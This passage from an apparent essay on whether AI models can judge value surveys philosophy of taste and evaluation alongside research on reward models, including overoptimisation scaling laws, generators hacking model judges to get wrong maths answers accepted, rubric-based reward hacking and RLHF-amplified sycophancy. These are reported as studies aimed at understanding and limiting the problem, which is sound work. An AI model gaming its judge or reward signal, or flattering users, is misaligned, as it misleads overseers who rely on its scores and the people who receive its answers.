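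In a later interview, published in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025), Chiang imagines a machine that produces a new and deeply moving image at every press of a button. He thinks nobody could respond with rapture to all of them, because knowing that another press will bring another image makes each one seem disposable. He concludes that a painting's value depends partly on how it came about and on the life of the person looking at it.

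If Chiang is right, any judge, human or model, who sees only the finished object is missing part of the evidence. Raters who compare two unlabelled outputs don't know how either was made, so a reward model trained on their choices can't learn it from them. However, Chiang's evidence is a guess about how people would react, and someone who remained enraptured would be a counterexample.

A developer could also tell a model judge where a work came from, for example that a seven-year-old wrote the fan letter, and its judgement could reflect that. The developer can't give the model a life in which receiving the letter matters, but a defender of the view who relies on this is returning to the argument from experience.

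### Authority

Economists have a narrower use for the word "judgement". In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, a decision maker chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world θ. A prediction s gives the probability of each state, and the best action is the x that maximises the expected payoff:

expected payoff of x = sum over all θ of P(θ | s) × u(x, θ)

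The function u gives the payoff from each action in each state. Textbook decision theory usually assumes u is known. Agrawal and colleagues ask how anyone comes to know it, and they define judgement as the effortful process of finding out.

Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 15% chance of fraud, and approving a fraudulent payment would cost the bank $200. If refusing an honest customer costs $20 in lost goodwill, the expected loss is $30 from approving and $17 from refusing, so the bank should refuse. If the bank instead values the lost goodwill at $50, the expected loss from refusing rises to $42.50 and the bank should approve, even though the predicted chance of fraud is still 15%.

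Prediction without judgement can even be worthless. Suppose a publisher can reprint a classic, worth 5, or publish a new novel, worth either 10 or 0. Next year's readers will be mostly teenagers or mostly adults, with equal probability. For each readership, the publisher initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the novel would be worth 10, independently of the other. If thinking the matter through costs nothing, the formulas in the chapter give these expected payoffs:

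| What the publisher has | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither prediction nor judgement | 5.0 |
| Perfect prediction of the readership | 5.0 |
| Judgement of the novel's value for each readership | 5.8 |
| Both | 7.0 |

Learning that the readers will be teenagers doesn't help a publisher who has no idea what the novel would be worth to teenagers. The expected value of publishing it is still 4, so the publisher reprints the classic.

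Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can judge, and nothing above establishes it. They considered the assumption reasonable because no AI at the time could work out people's preferences. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had already described how it might fail. Each time a person overrides a machine's recommendation because of some hidden drawback, the override becomes data, and with enough of it the machine can predict the person's judgement. They name three limits: rare events provide too few examples, privacy keeps data from the machine, and workers sabotage the training because they don't want to be replaced.

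The argument from authority is meant to hold even with this concession. Even if a model could perfectly predict which of ten logos a café owner would choose, it would still be up to the owner to decide what the café should look like. If the owner thinks it over and picks a different logo, the prediction was wrong, and the owner hasn't made an error by departing from it.

People also change what they want when they see new work. Rao's example is Mrs Higgins in Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, who in her youth dressed in the style of Rossetti's paintings when respectable fashion was different. A model trained on the judgements of the day would have rated her clothes poorly, and would have been right about the fashion of the time. Rao adds that a musician can become a new authority on what is good in jazz, whereas nobody can change the facts about dinosaurs. A clever enough model might predict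 a change of taste, but the change happens only when people adopt it.

People can have the authority to judge without judging accurately. A literary jury decides who wins its prize even if every critic thinks it chose the wrong book, and a critic who would have chosen better can't award it. Similarly, a model could judge novels better than the whole jury and still have no right to a vote. The argument from authority supports people's right to decide, but it is not evidence of how well people or models judge.

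A defender can reply that the two are harder to separate on questions of usefulness. Whether the café's logo succeeds depends partly on what the owner is trying to do, so the owner's considered decision helps set the standard an accurate judge would have to apply. The reply is much weaker for worth, because an owner can't make a dull novel good by declaring it so. Even on usefulness, an owner can be wrong about the means, for instance by choosing a logo that nobody can read on a cup.

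People can also easily lose a right to decide in practice. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, which belongs to whoever actually makes it. In their model, a person who monitors more kinds of decision judges each of them less well. The person therefore does best to concentrate on the cases where judgement matters most and let the machine's prediction settle the others, including some that the person would have decided better. When high-value cases become more common, the person narrows their attention further and the machine settles a wider range of decisions.

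Something similar happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed a shrinking share of the code as automated review spread. This could happen without anyone declaring the machines better judges. An organisation that wants people to keep real authority over what it accepts has to give them time to exercise that authority.

### What the arguments would rule out

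None of the four arguments would stop a model from predicting raters' verdicts, even if they are sound. They have different consequences for independent judgement (judging cases unlike any that raters have judged) and internalised judgement (judging when no score is at stake).

| Argument | Could a model have independent judgement? | Could a model have internalised judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Of usefulness, but not of beauty | Of usefulness, but not of beauty |
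| Stakes | Not where the given standard stops fitting the case | No, while nothing matters to the model |
| Choice | Yes, unless judging art takes a life of one's own | Not in making art, because the model means nothing by its choices |
| Authority | Yes | Yes, but without the right to settle what people should want |

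## The view that judging value is a learnable pattern

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume described the rules of art as general observations about what has pleased people "in all countries and in all ages". If he was right, good judgement follows a pattern that shows up in people's responses, and a model trained on enough of those responses might learn it. A generation later, Kant denied that a critic could use any rule to infer a work's beauty from its features.

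### Hume's true judges

Hume didn't count everyone's response equally. He thought it absurd to rank the translator John Ogilby as Milton's equal, even if some readers preferred him. His standard is the "joint verdict" of critics who have good sense, delicacy, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

Practice and comparison are the easiest of Hume's requirements for a model to meet. He wanted critics to study an art for a long time, read each important work more than once, and compare it with works from other ages and nations. A model can train on more poems than anyone could read in a lifetime.

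Good sense means seeing how the parts of a work fit together, whether the characters reason as people like them would, and whether the work achieves its purpose. A model shows some good sense if it notices that a detective's solution depends on a letter that burned in chapter two.

To judge without prejudice, a critic has to set aside friendship or rivalry with the author and take the position of the audience the work was made for. A model has no friendships to set aside, but it can learn other people's prejudices. If the reviewers in its training text looked down on romance novels, a model that learned to predict their judgements would rate those novels low too.

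Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

Hume expects a critic with delicacy to detect a faint ingredient and to be pleased or displeased by it. A laboratory instrument could detect the iron in the wine without feeling pleasure or displeasure. If delicacy requires the feeling, a model that feels nothing lacks it, which is the argument from experience again. But a model could have delicacy if delicacy only requires noticing small things and knowing how a good critic would respond to them.

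Even a model with all five marks of Hume's true judge would be only one judge, and Hume's standard is the joint verdict of such judges. If five critics each pick the better of two novels 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If the voters are instead copies of one model with the same 70% accuracy, and they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, however many vote.

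Hume also thought true judges were rare. He held that who they are is a question of fact, which people should settle by argument, as they do other disputed facts. A developer who trains a model on the choices of whoever is available skips that step. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) invokes Hume's joint verdict of true judges to support a judge model trained on citations, although citations come from everyone who publishes.

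Hume accepted that some disagreement is nobody's fault. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought no standard could settle which of these preferences is right. A model could account for these differences by learning what suits each kind of reader, but a reward model that gives each work a single score for all readers can't.

### Judging without rules

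The philosopher Frank Sibley gave a reason to doubt that a judgement of taste can be derived from a work's features. *Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) separates remarks that anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can make, such as that a painting uses pale colours, from remarks that require taste, such as that it is delicate or lacks balance. Sibley accepted that a painting is delicate because of its colours and lines, but argued that no description of them, however full, can prove that it is delicate.

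He contrasts this with intelligence. Being good at chess can only count in favour of calling someone intelligent, and enough evidence of that kind makes their intelligence impossible to deny. Aesthetic terms don't work this way: regular metre gives one poem its power and makes another monotonous, and a vase with all the usual features of delicacy (pale, slim, gently curved) may be insipid.

The only conditions Sibley accepts are negative. A painting that consists of a few very pale bars on a fawn ground can't be garish.

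This is a serious problem for a rubric that awards points for separate features, because it has to decide in advance whether regular metre earns points or loses them. A learned judge can let one feature change the effect of another. In a toy example, let r be 1 if a poem's metre is regular and m be 1 if the poem describes a march:

score = −r + 2 × r × m

The formula now adds a point for regular metre in a poem about a march and subtracts one in any other poem. Sibley would expect the next poem to break it too, and he denied that the difficulty was only extreme complexity. But his argument is about what would put a judgement beyond question. A judge can be right 95% of the time by relying on features that make the answer very likely without guaranteeing it.

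Sibley also says that people learn aesthetic terms "from samples and examples, not rules", which is roughly how developers train a reward model. But he also imagines a man without taste who studies which objects people call delicate, works out statistical generalisations, and often says the right thing. Sibley concludes that this man "has not seen, but guessed".

Sibley gives two testable reasons to expect the man to make mistakes. A slight change in an object might make the man's calculations wrong at any time, and he might not notice if other people told him that something was delicate when it wasn't and explained why. A tester could change one line of a poem so that good readers find it flat, and see whether a model's verdict changes. The tester could also give the model a false verdict with a plausible explanation, and see whether it rejects the verdict. A model that kept passing both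 tests on new poems would be much more reliable than the man Sibley describes. Sibley could still say that the model had seen nothing, but he would no longer have these reasons to expect it to be wrong.

Sibley discusses the step from a work's features to qualities such as delicacy. He treats the step from those qualities to a verdict on the whole work as a separate question.

### Whether an outsider could learn the pattern

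John McDowell raised a related doubt about moral words in a 1981 essay, *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*. For example, telling a friend that their haircut looks bad may be tactful a week before a job interview and tactless at their wedding, and saying nothing can be either. Tactful acts may have nothing in common that someone could pick out without understanding why people value tact. Philosophers use the term "shapelessness" for the idea that the things an evaluative word applies to may not form a group that can be described in non-evaluative terms.

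McDowell imagines an observer who hears a community apply a word of praise to some actions and withhold it from others. He doubts that such an observer could always learn to predict how the word would be used in new cases without even trying to understand the community's admiration. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg, 2007) compares this thought experiment to an anthropologist observing an alien community in an extremely disengaged way.

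The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that he saw no difficulty, because a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness can still predict whom others will call kind. They need only be confident about what other people will esteem. Blomberg thinks Hare missed the point by assuming that "kind" already had a descriptive meaning for the hard-bitten person to follow, which is what McDowell was questioning.

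Hare's example is still useful for thinking about models. The hard-bitten person predicts by asking what other people will esteem, so they have understood something of an outlook they don't share. McDowell said there "need be no difficulty" about predicting a community's judgements without sharing its admiration. He doubted that an observer could do so without trying to understand that admiration.

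A model trained on human writing learns from much more than the anthropologist's list of approved and disapproved actions. Its training data includes novels in which a tactless remark ends a friendship, and advice columns that explain what someone should have said instead. If the model learns to predict people's judgements by representing the concerns behind them, McDowell's thought experiment gives no reason to expect it to fail. The thought experiment gives more reason to doubt a model trained only on verdicts.

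The case for shapelessness itself is also incomplete. Väyrynen points out in *Shapelessness in Context* that McDowell claimed only to remove a "prejudice" against the idea and gave no positive argument that it is true. Väyrynen adds that if evaluative words are shapeless, many other words probably are too. For example, perhaps nothing unites all cases of pain except that they are painful, and "pain" isn't usually thought of as an evaluative word. If shapelessness is that common, it can't by itself explain why value would be harder for a model to learn than anything else.

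### The argument from finite learners

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that there must be a pattern. Their opponents include particularists, who, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, hold that good moral judgement doesn't depend on having a suitable stock of principles. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn a word such as "wrong" from a limited number of examples.
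2. They then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. If the wrong actions had nothing in common, the examples could give no guidance about new cases, and the learners' success would be luck.
4. So the wrong actions have something in common, and learners latch on to it.
5. Whether an action is wrong depends on what it is like in other respects, so the common pattern lies in those other respects, even if nobody can state it.

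*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) illustrates the dependence in step 5 with an example. Someone hears that a person broke a promise and thinks the action was wrong. They learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and decide the action was right. Then they learn that many more people died as a result, and return to their first view. Each change of mind follows new descriptive information.

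Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept that a feature may count in favour of one action and against another, as regular metre does with poems. The pattern they need may lie in the way many features combine.

Step 5 is the weakest. McDowell can accept that the wrong actions have something in common, but say that it is only their being wrong, which learners come to recognise by acquiring a moral outlook. A second argument from Jackson, Pettit and Smith is meant to block this reply. Its premise is that words apply to things because of how those things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) calls this premise a platitude and offers a limited defence of shapelessness against the argument. But even if every moral difference depends on some descriptive difference, the descriptive differences could have no pattern that a learner could use.

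A more modest version of the argument avoids this dispute. A good human judge's brain is a finite physical system, and it can get from the words of a story to a sound verdict. A model might therefore be able to do the same, whether or not anyone counts what it has learned as a descriptive pattern.

That still doesn't show that training will find the pattern. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features captured everything that mattered about a story. There would be 1,048,576 possible kinds of story, and every way of sorting them into good and bad would be a candidate pattern. Ratings of 10,000 different kinds would still leave 2 to the power of 1,038,576 candidates that fit every rating. A learner can judge new kinds correctly only if it already tends to favour the right sort of pattern.

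Children probably have an advantage in learning to judge value, because they get bored and frightened by much the same things as the adults who teach them, and so are likely to generalise in similar ways. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument begins from the success of human learners, but a neural network may favour different patterns. Testing is needed to find out whether networks and human learners tend to agree on new cases.

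The model's input also matters. When it judges a poem, it has the same words as a human reader, though it may miss how they sound aloud. A model that only reads descriptions of paintings is in the position Sibley thought hopeless, while one that processes the images has more evidence to use. With an office chair, people may care about how their back feels after six hours, which few of them write down in detail.

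### What a model may learn before anyone rates its work

The most optimistic reply is that a language model has already done most of this learning before it is trained on any ratings. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous quantity of text. The text includes book reviews, successive drafts of the same document, and programmers' comments on each other's code.

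Suppose the pretraining text includes short stories followed by reviews, and 30% of the reviews are negative. As in reward model training, the penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual verdict. A model that predicts a 30% chance of a negative review for every story has an average penalty of about 0.61. If a model instead uses the story to predict the verdict, and always gives the correct one a probability of 90%, its penalty falls to about 0.11. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for detecting whatever in a story leads reviewers to like or dislike it. Similarly, to predict which sentence an editor will cut, a model has to learn what editors object to.

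If pretraining has given a model something like a critic's sense of quality, later training only has to find it. Picking one of 1,024 ready-made standards takes ten comparisons if each comparison rules out half of those that remain. Choosing among all the possible patterns in the example with 20 features would take vastly more. This would explain how a small number of ratings could produce good judgement over a wide range of work.

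However, pretraining rewards the use of anything that helps to predict a review, not only the quality of the work. The author's reputation may help nearly as much, as may the name of the magazine, since some magazines mostly publish praise. Many reviews also appear without the work they discuss, so the model has to predict the verdict from other clues. These shortcuts don't help with an unpublished story by an unknown author, so testing the model on such stories would show whether it had learned more than reputation.

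A pretrained model has to predict bad critics as well as good ones. It learns how a publicist praises a thriller, how a jealous rival attacks it, and how a careful reader judges it. Even if the model contains all these outlooks, the ratings used in later training still have to single out the careful reader's. This is Hume's problem of finding the true judges, applied to the outlooks within a model.

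### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth (2020) makes a similar argument about human values in general. He asks whether AI systems might end up pursuing what people value without any special technique.

Wentworth begins with a reason for doubt. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about trees, but nothing in it would be labelled "tree". Similarly, a perfect simulation of some people would contain their values, but someone would still have to work out where. He concludes that predictive power alone isn't enough, and that the hard part is locating the values in the model.

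Neural networks trained to predict seem to have such labels, at least for trees. Researchers have found networks in which one neuron, or a simple combination of a few, becomes active in response to trees. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps only the information relevant to distant things. To someone across a field, it may matter that a tree is an oak, but not exactly where each of its molecules is. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it has to use summaries like this. Wentworth thinks human values may be part of the natural abstraction "human", much as branching patterns are part of "tree". He gave about a 70% chance that such networks represent human values in some simple form.

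Hume's examples suggest that artistic quality could be an abstraction of this kind. He observes that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased them in Paris and London, while a bad poet's fame is local and brief. A notion of quality that helps predict readers' responses across such different times and places would be useful to any system that models those responses. But training text is usually not spread evenly over two thousand years, and predicting this year's reviews also requires information about current fashions.

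Wentworth is least sure of the next step in his argument. Any data that developers collect about what people want is only a stand-in for what people value. He hopes that a system trained on this data would use the representation of those values it already has, because that is the easiest way to predict the data. For this to happen, the data must be good enough to point to those values but noisy enough that the system can't learn the quirks of how developers collected it. He warns that a level of noise that meets both conditions "may not even exist".

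The same difficulty could affect a model trained to judge short stories. Suppose the raters skim and give too much weight to the first paragraph, but their choices still match a careful reader's in 98 comparisons out of 100. A set of 200 comparisons contains only about four that could reveal the difference, and noise may hide them. The model may then fall back on a careful reader's standard that it learned in pretraining. A million comparisons contain about 20,000 revealing cases, enough for the model to learn to give the first paragraph too much weight, so the extra data would make it better at predicting the raters' choices but worse at judging stories.

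Wentworth gave this second step a 10% to 20% chance of working if the first one does. Multiplying by 70% gives 7% to 14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. He thought the chance of long-term success was perhaps half that. These are one person's guesses from 2020, and he was also unsure whether natural abstractions were the right way to think about the problem. He thought the most likely failure was that people would keep the systems that seemed to work, and so select for systems that look right to them.

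A model that only judges stories has less to get right than the systems Wentworth had in mind, because it has to identify the better story but doesn't need to have good stories as a goal. His 10% estimate is therefore probably too low for a judge. But a judge still has to learn a careful reader's standard from the ratings of people who skim. If developers can't recognise the better story themselves, they may keep a judge that makes the same mistakes as the raters.

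## The view that models learn approval rather than value

Someone can accept that value follows a learnable pattern but doubt that a model would learn it from people's verdicts. On this view, the model learns which works people approve of rather than which are good. The difference is small for ordinary work, because stories that readers like are usually better than stories they dislike. It grows when a generator searches for whatever wins approval, since some works win it for bad reasons.

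The view combines two claims. The first is that a judge's score can differ from the approval raters would give, and the second is that raters' approval can differ from the work's value. Most experiments on overoptimisation test only the first claim, so the second needs other support.

### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of a generator's answers changes as developers optimise harder for a reward model's score. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels, used them to select answers or train a generator, and then scored the results with the gold model.

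They measured the pressure on the generator by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is zero for an unchanged generator and grows as it gives answers that the original would rarely have given. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-N sampling follows a simple curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The first sets how fast quality rises at the start, and the second how fast the gains turn into losses. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and falls to 0.75 when d is 3. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N, so each value of d corresponds to a number of answers:

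| Answers to choose from (N) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is then no better than choosing from six, even though the smaller reward model gives the winner a much higher score. These constants are only illustrative, but the shape of the curve is well supported. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

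They found a similar formula for reinforcement learning, with log d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train a generator on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Random error in the scores can't explain the decline by itself. If a score is quality plus noise, and the two vary equally and follow normal distributions, a story that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better, and a story that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better. Choosing higher-scoring stories therefore still improves quality, by half the gain in score on average. A constant bias can't explain the decline either. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a judge that is equally generous to everything shifts its scores by a fixed amount, which can't make quality fall while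 the scores rise.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the search reaches answers unlike any in the training comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in those comparisons, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the search will find answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. This is a failure of independent judgement, because the model's standard stops working on answers unlike those the raters judged.

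Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. Gao and colleagues acknowledge an important limit, which is that the experiment doesn't capture any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. The original judge was also a model, and the experiment shows that a copy of it departs from the original when outputs are optimised against the copy.

### What newer experiments add

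Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the safe amount of pressure depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. In their theoretical model, comparisons carry information only about the answers that appear in them. More comparisons let a developer find the best of a larger set, but the best of a larger set is only slightly better. If the quality of stories follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 stories is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above.

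Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score. Under their rule, doubling the safe KL divergence requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million, so collecting more comparisons is a slow way to reduce overoptimisation. But the gold judge was again a reward model, and they have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a generator.

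School mathematics problems have known answers, so experiments on them don't need a gold model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small generators on such problems and rewarded them when a model judge accepted their solutions. The judge couldn't see the correct answers. A judge of three billion parameters went from accepting 57% of the smaller generator's answers to accepting 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With one judge of a billion parameters, acceptance reached 100% and only 2% of the answers were correct.

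Some of the accepted mistakes were easy to miss. In one solution, the larger generator set out every step of a problem about drawings correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, real quality rose before it fell, but Wang found no clear rise in accuracy with any of the judges. When Wang rewarded the larger generator for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so the judge's verdicts had held it back. The smaller generator made no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers. The strength of the judge also mattered. With a judge of seven billion parameters, the smaller generator's accuracy stayed at 33% and the judge's acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%.

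These were small models, but stronger ones show a similar pattern on open-ended questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to answer medical and scientific questions, using a model judge to assess each answer against a rubric. They then measured how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously disagreed with the judge about criteria it had newly counted as met. With a weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during the medical training, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

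The strong judge couldn't make up for faults in the rubric. After the medical training with that judge, the panel preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it followed the rubric, but preferred the original generator's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. Training made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to avoiding faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance encouraged long answers, though their evidence for this is correlational. The verdicts without the rubric also came from models, so the result shows that the two ways of judging conflict, but not which one careful human readers would support.

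Human raters can reward the wrong thing. If they tend to choose answers that agree with the user, a reward model can learn to favour agreement, and training with that reward model can then make a language model agree with users more. This can happen even when the reward model has accurately learned what raters approve of. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process and proposes a change to training that prevents the increase in agreement.

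Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the damage. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the generator never trains twice on the same rubric, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softer form of best-of-N sampling that doesn't always choose the highest-scoring answer. Developers can also stop training early, but they can't rely on the training score to tell them when quality has stopped improving. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge, the training score was still rising after the panel's score had begun to fall.

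### What a choice leaves open

Even a perfect record of people's choices wouldn't settle what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour:

p(R) = behaviour

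The same behaviour fits a rational person who wants R. It also fits an anti-rational person who wants the opposite, −R, and always picks the action that serves that want worst. And it fits a person who wants nothing and acts this way anyway. Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the anti-rational and indifferent descriptions, even though they sound absurd. A program that describes the anti-rational person is hardly longer than one that describes the rational person, since it only adds two minus signs. An explanation in which the person never makes mistakes is shorter still, because it needs little more than a list of what they do. A realistic explanation also has to record which actions were mistakes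 and how bad they were. Their example is an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are about as simple as any, and argue informally that realistic ones are more complex.

They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it, so they must share some assumptions about how wants lead to actions. A few such assumptions might be enough for a model too. Reward models already rely on one, since the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that raters are more likely to choose a work the more they value it over the alternative. This rules out a rater who always picks the worse story.

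This assumption gets the direction of people's preferences right, but it can't separate taste from systematic error. Imagine that raters choose the story with the happy ending 80% of the time when two stories are otherwise alike. The formula gives happy endings an advantage of about 1.39 points, the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2. The raters may think the happy ending makes a better story, or they may have read the stories at the end of a long day and mistaken relief for quality. A million more comparisons would make this estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right.

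A language model's pretraining text contains other evidence, such as people admitting that they only liked a film because they saw it on holiday, and critics explaining why a popular book is overrated. Strictly speaking, these remarks are also human behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to them. In practice, they could still teach a model the assumptions that people use to recognise each other's mistakes.

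But people don't fully agree on those assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A model would therefore have to learn from particular people how to tell taste from error.

### Values and estimates

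People's verdicts also depend on what they can see. In *The Pointers Problem*, another 2020 essay, Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn his values by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In some of the worlds, there is a genocide in a country that gets little attention. He would rank those worlds low if he knew about it, but most of the pictures don't show it. He marks a world down only when mass graves appear in its news, so the AI concludes that he wants genocides to stay out of the news.

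Wentworth wants other people to be happy, and an AI that only convinced him they were happy would not give him what he wants. His verdict can only record his estimate of how well things are going. It might help to ask him to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures, but then he would have to foresee all their consequences. Some of his values also never show in his choices, such as how much he cares about the happiness of people he will never meet or affect. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx calls predicting the rest of a person's values from such a limited sample "the value generalization problem".

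Wentworth also argues that some of the concepts people use may not match anything real. Someone might want ghosts to be happy, but a system with an accurate picture of the world would contain nothing that matched the wish. He accepts that many concepts, such as "tree", do match something real. If literary quality is like "tree", a model could have a concept that matches the reader's, but if critics' ideas of quality are partly confused, there may be no fact for the model to learn beyond what the critics say.

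The gap between estimates and reality matters most for usefulness. A company that orders a payroll program wants its employees to receive the right pay, but the manager who approves the program may have seen only a demonstration. Training on such approvals rewards a generator for making demonstrations look good, but not for handling cases they leave out. With a short story, most of what the reader values is on the page. The argument is therefore weaker for worth than for usefulness, though there are exceptions, such as a memoir that readers value because its author lived through the events.

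Developers can narrow the gap between approval and value by letting raters use a program for a month before they judge it. That makes each verdict more expensive, and even a month's use won't reveal a fault that appears only at the end of the tax year. The gap might also narrow if a model used a representation it already has of what people are trying to estimate. Wentworth hoped for this in *Alignment By Default*, but gave it only a modest chance of working.

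### Who judges the judge

Checking that a model judges well before relying on it also takes judgement. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their training judges against a panel of stronger models, and checked the panel against human graders. The panel's members agreed with the graders about as closely as human graders agree with one another. Someone who doubts the graders could ask experts to check them, but could then doubt the experts too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and notes that nobody can observe the true quality.

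A check also covers only the cases it was run on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a model judge that its developers tuned on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the judge matched them only 51.9% of the time.

Human critics face the same regress, but few people conclude that all criticism is worthless. Readers come to trust a critic whose recommendations have turned out well. Critics also give reasons, which a reader can check by rereading the chapter they criticized, and critics correct one another's mistakes. None of this requires a final judge whom everyone accepts in advance, and a model judge could in principle earn trust in the same ways.

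Optimisation makes a judge's track record less reliable, though. An editor builds a record on stories written for many purposes. A model judge used in training scores stories from a generator that is adapting to the judge's mistakes, so its accuracy on earlier stories overstates its accuracy on later ones. A generator can also adapt much faster than a novelist writing to please a prize jury, because it can try thousands of stories in a day, while the novelist may finish one book in three years. If training has made models better at persuading people, the value of a judge's reasons is also in doubt.

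Copies of one model share its mistakes and can't correct them, but new human verdicts can. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers collected fresh verdicts during reinforcement learning and retrained the reward model k times. If the constants in their formula stay the same in each round, the final gold score rises by

b × d × log k

so going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. They derived this from their formula and didn't test it. It also has an obvious cost, because each round takes more of the human attention that model judges are supposed to save.

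The regress is a reason for developers to keep collecting human verdicts for as long as they train a generator against a judge, instead of certifying the judge once and continuing to use it. It doesn't justify trusting people over models in general.

### Evidence that would count against the view

The most direct test would be to train a judge model only on the choices of the raters who skim, then check whether its verdicts match theirs or those of careful readers on stories where the two groups disagree. If its verdicts matched those of the careful readers, and continued to as the training data grew, the model would have learned something better than the verdicts it was trained on.

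Researchers could also test a judge by training a generator against it for a long time, saving stories from each stage, and having experts compare them without knowing which stage they came from. If the view is right, the experts' ratings will eventually fall while the judge's scores keep rising. If the ratings kept rising well beyond the KL divergence that Aouad and colleagues' rule allows, that would be evidence against the view.

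Some evidence of this kind already exists. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical generators on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The generator trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The generator trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. However, HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward answers for including things, and when the panel judged without a rubric, it preferred the original generator's answers to those of the generator trained with the strong judge.

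Wentworth's argument suggests a test using programs with hidden faults. Raters could approve or reject programs after watching demonstrations, while the researchers knew which programs had a fault that the demonstrations didn't show. If the view is right, a judge trained on those approvals would approve a faulty program as readily as a sound one, even when the fault was visible in the code. A judge that consistently rated the faulty programs lower would be responding to whether they worked. No experiment could refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but it would matter much less in practice if ordinary training regularly produced judges that passed tests like these.

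## Whether judging is easier than producing

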